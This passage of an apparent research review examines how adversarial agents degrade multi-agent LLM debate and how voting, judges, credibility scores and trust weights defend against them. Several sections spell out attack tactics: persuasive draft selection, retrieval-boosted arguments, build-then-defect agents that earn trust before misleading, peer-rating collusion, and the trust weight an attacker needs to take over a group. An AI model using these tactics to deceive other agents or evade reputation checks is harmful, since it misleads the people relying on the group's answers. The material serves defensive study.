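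GPT-4o held up much better. During the debate, the accuracy of its majority vote rose by 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and 8.8 on the legal task, and fell by about 6 on each of the other two tests. But GPT-4o also played the adversary, and did so badly. On MMLU, the adversary gave the correct answer to a third of the questions in the first round and 16% in the last, despite its assignment. Some of the fall in agreement came from the adversary abandoning correct answers that the other agents also held. The experiment therefore can't show how well GPT-4o would resist an adversary that gave wrong answers more consistently.

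Even in TruthfulQA debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion over the rounds. Warning the honest agents that someone might be misleading them helped most but not all models.

### Stronger arguments for a wrong answer

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried to strengthen the adversary's arguments by having it write several drafts in each round. Another model compared each draft with a bare assertion of the right answer and picked the most convincing draft. On TruthfulQA, this raised GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points and turned GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5.0. Giving the adversary background text about the question had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o's gain shrank to 0.5 points, but GPT-3.5's loss also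 shrank slightly.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that one adversary lowers a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raises agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. They too find that choosing among drafts can strengthen the attack, and so can retrieval, even when the retrieved text is poor. They do not specify in the abstract whether the figures are percentage points. A group that starts at 60% would end at 36% after a relative fall of 40%, but at 20% after a fall of 40 points. Amayuelas and colleagues report nearly the same range, 10% to almost 40%, and give differences in percentage points in their tables, so Kraidia and colleagues probably mean points too. The two papers report such similar ranges and test such similar defences that the later one adds little independent support.

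A persuasive agent need not be malicious. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. When an agent changed its verdict, the researchers recorded whose reasoning it cited. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in 1.3% of cases, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three. These counts rely on the agents' own accounts of why they changed, but they suggest that a confident agent that rarely changes its verdict can have a lot of influence without being especially accurate.

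### Voting before or after the debate

If the group votes on the answers from the propose phase, the adversary has one false vote and no other influence. The group loses the corrections that debate would have produced, but these seem to be worth little. Choi and colleagues found that voting without debate did better than debate with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, the vote alone averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. Much of the gap with Qwen comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and a two-round debate among all five agents scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead of the best debate even without the arithmetic test.

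Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate less erratic by favoring the majority's answer. In one version an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of Qwen's debates by roughly two to five points, but neither was more accurate than the vote without debate.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that debate slightly improved accuracy. They ran three copies of a small open model through three rounds of debate on a 2,400-question benchmark. In a control condition, the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, though the last gain could be chance.

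Debate had a larger effect on errors that all the agents shared. With Qwen, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer on 9.8% of questions after debate, compared with 6.6% after reconsidering alone. With Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents agreed on that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time with both models, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reconsidering alone.

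Batra and colleagues also used the formula for correlated votes from the first section to calculate how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, so three matching answers were hardly better evidence than one. Agents that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

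If debate adds 1.2 points when every agent is honest, and an attack causes the 9- to 26-point losses that the four weaker models suffered on TruthfulQA, then voting before the debate is better when more than 4–12% of debates contain an adversary, depending on the model. This is only a rough guide to the risk, because the calculation mixes models and questions from different experiments. GPT-4o would have no such threshold on TruthfulQA, since its debates helped even with an adversary present.

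### How debate removes disagreement

Debate may leave a group with little disagreement to settle by vote. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, which test programs could check. Before debate, only 25% of the verdicts were unanimous, and 16% were 4–3 splits, where one changed vote would reverse the result.

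The models then read each other's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning. Some of their later replies contained no usable verdict, so Shu compares the rounds on the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a usable verdict in every round. These were easier than average, and the models agreed on 39.5% of them before the debate. After one round they agreed on 95.2%, and the number of 4–3 splits fell from ten to two. After three rounds they agreed on 99.3%. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

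The majority's errors became much harder to spot. Before the debate, the majority was wrong 24 times, and in 16 of those cases at least one model had dissented, which could have prompted a closer look. After three rounds, the majority was wrong 22 times, and the vote was unanimous each time.

This largely rules out reweighting as a remedy. If every agent gives the same answer, that answer wins under any positive weights because no other answer receives any weight. Negative weights would help only if they made the total negative, and the group would then reject every unanimous answer, including the correct ones. In Shu's data, the models disagreed on 176 of the 291 pieces of code before the debate. They still disagreed on only 14 after one round and two after three. Even perfectly accurate trust scores could not have corrected any of the 22 errors that remained.

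An outside vote works no better. Shu replaced each model's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the test cases. Before the debate, this changed the group's verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, always for the better, and after one round of debate it never did. Shu advises checking answers before the agents see each other's verdicts or even take a second look.

As a control, Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts. Unanimity on a matched set of 280 pieces of code rose from 43% to 84%, about 80% of the rise under full debate. Showing the real verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of the rise, and adding the reasoning raised unanimity by only another 4.3 points. The displayed verdicts mainly affected which way the models moved. In the real debate, 96% of changed votes went towards the majority the model had seen, and when Shu substituted random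 verdicts, 89.5% went towards the random majority.

Batra and colleagues found much less convergence without communication. Among groups that started out divided, only about 36% were unanimous after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, compared with 94–99% after twelve rounds of debate. Differences in design may explain why this result differs from Shu's. Shu's models gave yes-or-no verdicts with random sampling turned off, while Batra's agents sampled their answers and often had more than two options. Shu's figure also includes cases on which the models agreed from the start.

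The two studies also differ on how much arguments matter. In Shu's panels, reasoning added little to the bare verdicts, but in Batra's tests, another agent's reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much as that agent's bare answer did. A lone adversary depends on its arguments because the displayed majority is usually against it. Colluding agents can supply part of a majority themselves, so they may need less skill at arguing.

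Wu, Li and Li (2025) found that pressure from the majority suppressed independent correction, but effective teams still overturned a wrong consensus. Their paper, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. The agents' reasoning ability and team diversity mattered most, while changing the order of discussion or showing the agents' confidence helped little. This is consistent with GPT-4o's better results under attack, although a more capable adversary would presumably argue better too.

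### Overruling the majority

If the agents still disagree after a debate, a designer could let another model decide whether to overrule the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three agents answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then over two rounds of debate. They ended with a 2–1 split on 686 questions. That is many more than Shu's results would suggest, perhaps because the researchers gave the agents different roles and told one of them to resist conformity. The minority agent was right in 175 of the splits. Siding with the minority in only those cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

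GPT-4o, acting as the judge, read the full debate logs and reversed the majority 164 times. It was right 70 times and wrong 94 times, a precision of 42.7%. Since each wrong reversal cancels a right one, the net effect is

(70 − 94) / 1,754 = −1.37 percentage points.

The judge did better than chance at picking out correct minorities, since reversing splits at random would have been right only 25.5% of the time. But reversals improve accuracy only if they are right more than half the time, which is hard to achieve when the majority is usually right.

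He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier. It uses 22 features of each debate, in three groups:

- ten describe how the agents argued, such as how often they changed position, whether the minority held firm, which side brought new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning;
- four describe the vote, such as the margin and the number of different answers at the start and end;
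- eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing the answer, and flags things like logical gaps and agents that switched sides without giving a real reason.

The classifier is a LightGBM model, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. He and colleagues split the 686 debates into five parts, trained the model on four and made predictions for the fifth, repeating this until every debate had a prediction. The model outputs the probability that the minority is right, and the system reverses the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold. They chose a threshold for each benchmark to maximise the net gain while keeping at least 95% of correct majorities in place.

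The resulting system made only 48 reversals, of which 39 were right and 9 wrong, for a precision of 81.2% and a net gain of 1.71 points. The gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure it. A single threshold for all six benchmarks, tuned in the same way, gave a gain of 1.08 points. All 11 reversals on grade-school mathematics were right, while seven of the nine wrong reversals were on science and technology questions. Most of the useful information came from the ten features describing how the agents argued, which alone gave a gain of 1.25 points. Removing GPT-4o's ratings lowered the full gain only to 1.43 points.

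Much of the reasoning in a debate log may be justification written after the model had settled on its answer, so it can mislead readers about why an agent changed its mind. When agents were about to change their answer, Batra and colleagues forced them to answer after reading the other agents' messages but before writing any reasoning. With Qwen, the forced answer already matched the eventual new one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents changed their minds alone.

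Judges can also be persuaded. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one copy of a model explain a correct answer neutrally and another argue forcefully for a false one, while a third chose between them and rated its confidence. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main measure divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong decisions by its total confidence in all decisions, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one. Judges often chose the false answer with high confidence, and Phi-4, one of the larger models, was fairly confident even when wrong. Ignoring a judge's less confident decisions would therefore not reliably remove its mistakes. However, the honest side had instructions not to persuade, and a judge might do better when both sides argue their case.

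He and colleagues did not include an adversary in their debates, and their classifier may handle one poorly. In six of its nine wrong reversals, the mistaken minority agent behaved much like a correct one, for example by holding its position or bringing in seemingly independent arguments. In Amayuelas's experiments, the adversary is instructed to do both on every question. A classifier trained on debates without an adversary could treat this persistence as evidence that the adversary is right, and overturn a majority that had resisted it.

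## Credibility scores learned from each agent's contribution

The judge and the classifier that He and colleagues tested assess each debate separately, so they ignore whether an agent has misled the group before. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) instead gives each agent a credibility score that carries over from one debate to the next. The score falls when the agent helps produce a wrong answer and rises when it helps produce a right one. In most of the paper's tests, three of the five agents are adversaries, so one would expect a majority vote to fail.

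### How the score changes

Each question takes five steps:

1. The agents answer alone, exchange messages and revise their answers.
2. The system combines the answers, using the agents' current credibility scores.
3. A judge gives the combined answer a reward r between −1 (wrong) and 1 (right), comparing it with a reference answer if there is one.
4. The system estimates each agent's contribution cᵢ to the combined answer. The contributions sum to 1.
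5. It multiplies each agent's score by (1 + η · cᵢ · r), where η is a learning rate.

Every score starts at 0.5, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in their experiments. If an agent contributed 0.4 to an answer with a reward of −1, its score falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.48.

Each further such round removes another 4%, so halving the score takes 17 rounds. For an agent with an equal share of 0.2, it takes 35. Littlestone and Warmuth's rule with β = ½ halves the score after one error.

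Slow learning prolongs the group's errors when adversaries are in the majority. Suppose three adversaries always defend the same wrong answer and contribute 0.3 each, while two honest agents contribute 0.05 each. In a weighted vote, the honest agents win only once each of their scores is more than 1.5 times an adversary's. The group gives the wrong answer for all 16 rounds it takes to get there.

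Contribution measures only how much an agent influenced the answer, and the reward determines whether that influence counts for or against the agent. A persuasive adversary that wins over the whole group therefore loses more credibility than one that the others ignore. A rule that checks only final answers would miss an adversary that misleads the others and then switches to the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues think adversaries sometimes did this in their debates.

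The system uses the scores in two ways. In groups whose agents don't communicate, it converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the embeddings, weighted by credibility score, and returns the answer closest to that average (the centroid). This also works for essays and proofs, where too few answers match exactly to count votes. In groups that communicate, a coordinator model reads all the answers and their scores and writes the final answer.

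Both methods differ from the weighted vote in the first section. The scores never become negative, so even an agent that is always wrong pulls the centroid towards its answer, whereas its log-odds weight would count against that answer. A coordinator can read the scores and still side with the lower-scoring agents.

### Shapley values

For agents that don't communicate, the contributions come from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a team's reward among its members. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order, and record how much the reward changes when agent i joins. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. With two agents there are only two orders to average, as in an example in *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide rewards among self-interested agents. In general,

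φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) )

where S runs over every group that excludes agent i, |S| is its size and R(S) is the reward its combined answer would earn.

For example, suppose three agents decide by majority vote. Agent A is right, while B and C give the same wrong answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or an empty team 0, so the whole team earns −1. If A joins first, the reward rises from 0 to 1. If A joins second, it turns a wrong answer into a tie, and the reward rises from −1 to 0. If A joins last, the reward stays at −1. Each position is equally likely, so A's Shapley value is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The same calculation gives B and C −0.83 each, and the three values sum to the team's reward of −1.

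The update requires contributions that sum to 1, so the system has to divide these values by the team's reward, which is −1 here. This gives A a contribution of −0.67 and B and C 0.83 each. Multiplying by the reward then raises A's score from 0.5 to 0.533 and lowers B's and C's to 0.458. Without the division, the update would lower A's score even though A was right, and raise B's and C's even though they were wrong.

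Shapley values also avoid rewarding duplicated work twice. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), which trains teams of agents, gives an example in which two members report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. If every member receives the team's reward, the third gets as much as the others, and if each member is rewarded for its own success, the same finding is rewarded in full twice. Shapley credit splits the reward for the finding between the two members who reported it and penalizes the third for its wrong claims.

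The drawback is the amount of computation required. Five agents can form 31 teams, and twenty can form more than a million. If the agents don't communicate, the system can reuse their answers and only has to recombine them for each team. But an agent's answer after a debate depends on who took part, so each smaller team would have to hold its own debate. If a language model combines the answers or sets the reward, each team also needs extra model calls.

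For groups that communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues have a judge estimate how much each agent contributed. The judge reads the agents' messages, their answers and the final answer, then gives each agent a score between 0 and 1, with all the scores summing to 1. It can tell from the messages which agents changed their answers after hearing from which others. The agents never see the scores, which makes it harder for them to adjust their behavior to earn better ones.

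Ebrahimi and colleagues report that judged contributions produce credibility scores much like those from Shapley values. Their evidence is that the score curves from groups that communicated look similar to those from groups that didn't. A stronger test would apply both methods to the same debates, at least in small groups where running every possible team is feasible.

### Honest agents in a team that was wrong

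An honest agent that persuades the group to accept its wrong answer loses as much credibility as an adversary with the same contribution. It can regain most of this loss in the next round, where contributing 0.4 to a right answer raises its score from 0.48 to 0.4992. Over many rounds, an influential honest agent's score rises in a team that is usually right and falls in one that is usually wrong, even if it is the team's most accurate member.

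An honest agent that disagreed with a wrong answer also does worse under a judge than under Shapley values. In the Shapley example, A's score rose because the team would have done better if it had listened to A. The contributions a judge assigns can't be negative, so the best it can do for A is assign 0, which leaves A's score unchanged. A judge may also blame an agent for trying to repair an earlier error. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) objects for this reason to rules that treat every message after the first error as invalid.

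However, the published examples don't quite follow the formula. The table shows one multiple-choice question, which the team answered with C when the correct answer was B, for a reward of −1. An X apparently marks a reply without a usable option.

| Agent | First answer | Last answer | Judged contribution | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | 0.00 | 0.484 → 0.494 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.00 | 0.361 → 0.369 |
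| 3 | B | X | 0.40 | 0.403 → 0.395 |
| 4 | B | C | 0.40 | 0.456 → 0.447 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.20 | 0.514 → 0.514 |

Under the formula, no score can rise after a negative reward, but two do. The numbers fit if the system first subtracts the average contribution of 0.2, making the multiplier 1 + η(cᵢ − 0.2)r. Agents with little influence on a wrong answer would then gain, which helps honest dissenters, but agents with little influence on a right answer would lose, even if they gave that answer themselves. Scores would also change more slowly, so an agent that contributes 0.4 to wrong answers would take 35 rounds instead of 17 to lose half its score.

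Ebrahimi and colleagues present this example as a success because neither of the two honest agents lost credibility and the judge traced the error to agent 4. But three agents avoided a penalty, so at least one of them was an adversary. Agent 5 gave the team's wrong answer throughout and kept the highest score in the group. Agent 3 never gave that answer, yet the judge assigned it 40% of the responsibility. None of these scores could repair the harm done by the debate itself. Three of the five first answers were right, so a majority vote before the exchange would have been correct, but by the end no agent still held the right answer.

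The paper's other example shows that the coordinator doesn't always follow the scores. The correct answer was D. Two agents ended on D and two on C, and the coordinator chose C. The two that ended on D had a combined score of 0.894, against 0.880 for the other two, so a weighted vote would have narrowly chosen D. The largest penalty then went to an agent that had ended on D. The penalty is defensible because that agent had supported C earlier in the exchange, but an agent that had supported C throughout was not penalized.

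### Gains over an unweighted coordinator

The main tests used five copies of one small open model as agents. Two were honest, and three were instructed to make plausible mistakes without revealing their role. GPT-4o mini was the judge. In the random-links setup, the system drew six random links between agents for each question, and linked agents exchanged answers. In the chain setup, the system ordered the agents by credibility score, and each agent communicated only with its neighbors.

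The table gives accuracy with credibility scores and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over the same kind of coordinator without them. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems and MATH contains harder ones. MMLU-MS is the high-school mathematics and statistics part of MMLU. Researchy Questions contains search queries with no single right answer.

| Model and setup | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | Researchy Questions |
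|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral 7B, random links | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (no gain given) | 59.0 (+17) |
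| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

The scores helped in 22 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 5 to 20 points. One gain of 51 points is hard to attribute to the scores alone, because it implies that the unweighted coordinator scored 1% on questions where other groups did far better. Something else probably went wrong in that run. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 6% to 12%, which shows how little a weighting scheme can do for a weak model.

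The credibility scores helped less among Llama agents that didn't communicate. Compared with an unweighted centroid, they raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU-MS. On the two open-ended mathematics tests, much of the gain came from turning partly correct answers into fully correct ones.

On GSM8K, though, the group did better without communicating. The unweighted centroid of Llama's independent answers was right 54.0% of the time, while the coordinator with credibility scores was right 47.5% of the time after the agents had exchanged messages over random links. Debate seems to have lowered accuracy by more than the scores raised it. On MATH, the group did better after communicating, with 33.0% for the unweighted coordinator compared with 27.0% for the unweighted centroid of independent answers. Since the setups also combine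 answers differently, neither comparison isolates the effect of debate.

### Comparison with a majority vote

Beating an unweighted coordinator is a modest achievement if a majority vote does even better. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared credibility scoring with a majority vote on 100 questions from each of two tests, with three adversaries among the five agents. On MMLU-MS, credibility scoring came first and the majority vote second with all three models. The order was reversed on GSM8K.

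Ebrahimi and colleagues explain why majority voting did so well with a majority of adversaries by pointing out that the adversaries often switched to the right answer. Some may have switched to hide their role after misleading the other agents, and some may have been convinced by an honest agent's arguments. If one honest agent keeps the right answer and enough adversaries switch to it, that answer wins the vote. Adversaries more committed to their wrong answers would presumably do more damage.

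The paper attributes the defeat on GSM8K to the contribution scores. Long mathematical reasoning is hard to assess, so the judge misjudges each agent's influence, and the resulting credibility scores sometimes favor adversaries. Majority voting doesn't use these scores, so the errors don't affect it.

The form of the answers may also matter. The adversaries in these tests were told to be wrong, but not to agree on a particular wrong answer. GSM8K answers are numbers, so three adversaries will often give three different wrong ones, and two honest agents that agree then win with two votes. A four-option question has only three wrong options. If both honest agents are right and three adversaries each pick a wrong option at random, at least two adversaries pick the same one 78% of the time. With ties settled by a coin toss, the honest pair wins only 56% of the time. This would explain why the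 majority vote did better on GSM8K, but colluding adversaries could remove the advantage by agreeing on one wrong number.

The coordinator is another possible cause. On GSM8K with random links, credibility scores raised its accuracy by 6 to 10.5 points, but it still trailed the majority vote, so without the scores it must have trailed by even more. Perhaps having a small model synthesize five answers loses more accuracy than the scores add. Comparing majority votes with and without credibility weights would show what the scores add without a coordinator, but Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

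They also varied the number of adversaries from one to four, again on MMLU-MS. Accuracy with credibility scores stayed within two points of 31%, while the simpler methods, including the majority vote, fluctuated and never exceeded 24%. The advantage is consistent, but both figures are low, since random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. If the scores worked by directing the coordinator to honest agents, accuracy should also rise as honest agents replace adversaries. It was no better with four honest agents than with one, so the system was not making much use of the additional honest agents.

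In another test with four adversaries in a chain, credibility scoring again performed best. But only that method had its chain ordered by credibility, so the result does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of who speaks to whom.

The number of links mattered more. On MMLU-MS, credibility scoring was roughly 10 points ahead of the other methods, whose accuracy dropped sharply as communication increased. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so a 10-point gap in any single run is suggestive but not conclusive. Credibility scoring stopped improving at six links and became less accurate beyond seven. More links also lengthen the log that the judge reads. The system compresses logs that exceed the judge's limit, which can remove the exchange in which an adversary changed another agent's answer.

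### Dependence on the judge

The judge affects every score twice, through the reward and through the contributions. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the Qwen group's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. That is a drop from 75.5% to 21.5% if they mean percentage points, or to about 35% if they mean a relative decrease. Either way, the group did far worse than the 65% it had reached without credibility scores. The weak judge sometimes couldn't follow the required format, and in one case it returned two contributions for a team of five.

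GPT-4o mini also failed on programming tasks. On 50 problems from HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, a single Llama agent solved 32% before communicating and 16% afterwards. The coordinator with credibility scores solved 16% when the agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random. The judge had a reference solution and a set of tests for each problem, but it often gave incorrect code the full reward of 1, which raised the credibility scores of the agents responsible. Running the tests would have taken less compute and been more reliable than asking a language model to read them.

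A stronger judge might avoid these errors, but Ebrahimi and colleagues doubt that the group would then be worth having, because a judge much better than the agents could answer the question itself. They make the same objection to an earlier system that relied on a stronger model to check its agents' work.

The objection is weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding it, or where a reference answer exists. But a designer with a reference answer could also mark each agent's answer right or wrong and update its weight directly. The judge's estimate of influence would then have to improve the weights enough to outweigh its errors. It could do that against an adversary that persuades others and then changes its own answer, though the experiments don't measure how often the judge catches one.

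More recent evidence suggests that assigning blame remains difficult for larger models. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined tests in which a judge must find the agent or step responsible for a failure. On Aegis, a collection of multi-agent conversations, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of faulty agents 20.7% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, barely more than the 49.2% for blaming every agent. In single-agent logs from another test, GPT-4.1, o3 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step in 56–59% of cases.

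Training a model specifically to find the faulty step doesn't necessarily help. Xu and Gao trained small judges that found it in almost all of these logs, scoring 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. But the judges had learned that the recorded reasoning stopped right after the error, which was a side effect of how the test's designers had inserted the errors. When Xu and Gao added further reasoning after that point, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. A credibility system that used such a judge would do very well in testing but penalize the wrong agents in use.

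Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using several judges to reduce the errors. This could work if the judges decide independently, but letting them debate may reintroduce the original problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time alone and 87.0% after a debate among three copies. When the copies disagreed at first, incorrect arguments swayed the correct judge in 35–40% of cases. A debate with two weaker models lowered accuracy to 84.5%. A small model can therefore judge fairly well whether an answer is right, at least on some tasks, but working out who influenced whom is a different and probably harder job.

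### Adversaries that never earn trust

All the adversaries in Ebrahimi's experiments were instructed to mislead from the first question, so the experiments didn't test a build-then-defect attack, in which an agent earns credibility before it starts to mislead. The scores may cope poorly with such an attack, because the small score updates that protect an honest agent from one bad round would also protect a defector. It could contribute 0.4 to a wrong answer 17 times before losing half its score.

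*DRF*, a reputation filter by Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), has agents rate one another's solutions and gives more weight to ratings from agents with higher reputations. Each agent's reputation starts at 0.5, rises when its task score is above a set threshold and falls when the score is below it. The system then picks agents for the next task by reputation and cost, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Choosing three of 18 agents, it solved 92.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with 88.3% for DyLAN, an earlier method that also uses peer ratings. On logic puzzles, choosing five of 18 agents, it scored 70.5%, compared with 66.2% for DyLAN. The agents were all the same model, DeepSeek-R1, instructed to work at low, medium or high ability, so the weak ones were easy to identify. Lou and colleagues don't compare their system with a plain majority vote.

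Peer ratings avoid the need for a stronger judge, but they let adversaries influence everyone's reputation. Ebrahimi and colleagues criticize DyLAN for this. In DRF, agents can't rate themselves, but colluders can still rate one another highly. The reputation weights limit this only slightly, because a rater with reputation 0.9 counts just 2.2 times as much as one with 0.1. DRF's printed formula for lowering reputations also subtracts less for worse answers, which contradicts the stated aim and is presumably a misprint.

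The greater risk comes from agents with high reputations. Lou and colleagues treat agents with a reputation of 0.9 or more as trustworthy and exempt them from further reputation checks. At the default settings, an agent that starts at 0.5 and earns a task score of 0.9 every round reaches that level in 18 rounds. It could then defect without losing its reputation.

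## Trust weights shown to agents during the debate

Trust scores can't correct a wrong answer once every agent agrees on it, as in Shu's panels, so they have to be applied earlier, while the agents are still reading each other's messages. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) attach a trust score to every message and tell the agents to rely most on the peers with the highest scores. They base this defence on a model of how opinions spread through human groups, which also predicts how much an attacker gains from being trusted.

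### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Early mathematical models of group opinion, such as Morris DeGroot's from 1974, had people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, which normally ends in consensus. In the model from *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990), whatever shaped a person's first opinion keeps acting on it throughout the discussion, so a group can settle into lasting disagreement. Researchers have tested this model in experiments with small and medium-sized groups, which is unusual for such a model, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

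For language-model agents, an opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Let sᵢ be agent i's first opinion and bᵢ(t) its opinion in round t. The next opinion is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t).

- The first term pulls the agent back to its first opinion. Its strength γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's stubbornness.
- The second term retains the current opinion. An agent with a high αᵢ changes slowly, but if γᵢ is zero it can end up anywhere.
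- The third term is the influence of peers. The trust weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

Suppose an agent first gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 and now gives it 0.6, while its peers' weighted average is 0.3. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, its next opinion is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.52. The agents only exchange ordinary text and report their probabilities, and the researchers fit the equation afterwards.

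### How one stubborn agent takes over

If no agent is attached to its first opinion (γ = 0) and all of them listen to their peers, the group converges on a shared opinion. If one agent instead has α = 1, it never changes its opinion, and every agent connected to it, directly or through others, eventually adopts that opinion. This happens even if the stubborn agent is incompetent or has a poor reputation, because the others move slightly towards it in every round and nothing pulls them back.

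A low trust weight only slows this down. If five agreeable agents start with the same opinion, have α = 0.5 and each give the stubborn agent a weight of 0.2, they close 10% of the remaining gap in each round and 65% of the original gap after ten rounds. At a weight of 0.05, they close 22% of it in ten rounds. Since real debates stop after a fixed number of rounds, this delay may be enough protection.

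Some stubbornness among the honest agents prevents a complete takeover. If they all have the same γ and α, each one's final opinion is a blend of its own first opinion, with weight 1 − ψ, and its peers' final opinions, with weight ψ, where

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα).

Abedini and colleagues call ψ the agents' susceptibility to peers. It falls as either γ or α rises. With α = 0.5, a stubbornness γ of only 0.11 gives ψ = 0.8.

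### The attacker's share of the final opinion

The final opinions are weighted averages of the first ones, so it is possible to calculate how much of the outcome comes from the attacker. In a fully connected group, where every agent reads every other, let each honest agent give the attacker weight w, and let x be the attacker's share of an honest agent's final opinion. A fraction ψ of that opinion comes from peers. Of this, w comes straight from the attacker, and the remaining 1 − w comes from honest peers whose opinions already contain the share x. So

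x = ψ (w + (1 − w) x), which gives x = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)).

The attacker's own opinion is entirely its own, so its share of the average opinion of N agents is (1 + (N − 1)x)/N. For six agents and ψ = 0.8:

| Weight given to the attacker | Share of each honest agent's opinion | Share of the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 (same as other peers) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
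| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With equal weights, the attacker's direct influence on each honest agent is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It grows to 0.44 because the honest agents also pass on to each other what they have absorbed. The attacker controls more than half of the average opinion once w exceeds

((N − 2)/N) × (1 − ψ)/ψ,

which is 0.17 here, so a single attacker with no special reputation already controls more than half. Halving its weight to 0.1 takes that control away, while a build-then-defect attacker that has earned a weight of 0.5 controls nearly three quarters.

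A small change in weight can also change every honest agent's vote at once. Suppose a question has five options, and each honest agent initially gives the right one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.075 each. The attacker gives one wrong option a probability of 1. At w = 0.1, the honest agents end with 0.50 on the right answer and 0.34 on the attacker's. At w = 0.2, they end with 0.39 and 0.49, and all five vote for the wrong answer. The switch happens at about w = 0.16.

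Adding honest agents helps only if it dilutes the attacker's weight. With 20 agents and equal weights, the attacker's share of the average opinion falls from 0.54 to 0.22. But if the attacker keeps a weight of 0.5 because of its record, its share stays above 0.66 however large the group becomes.

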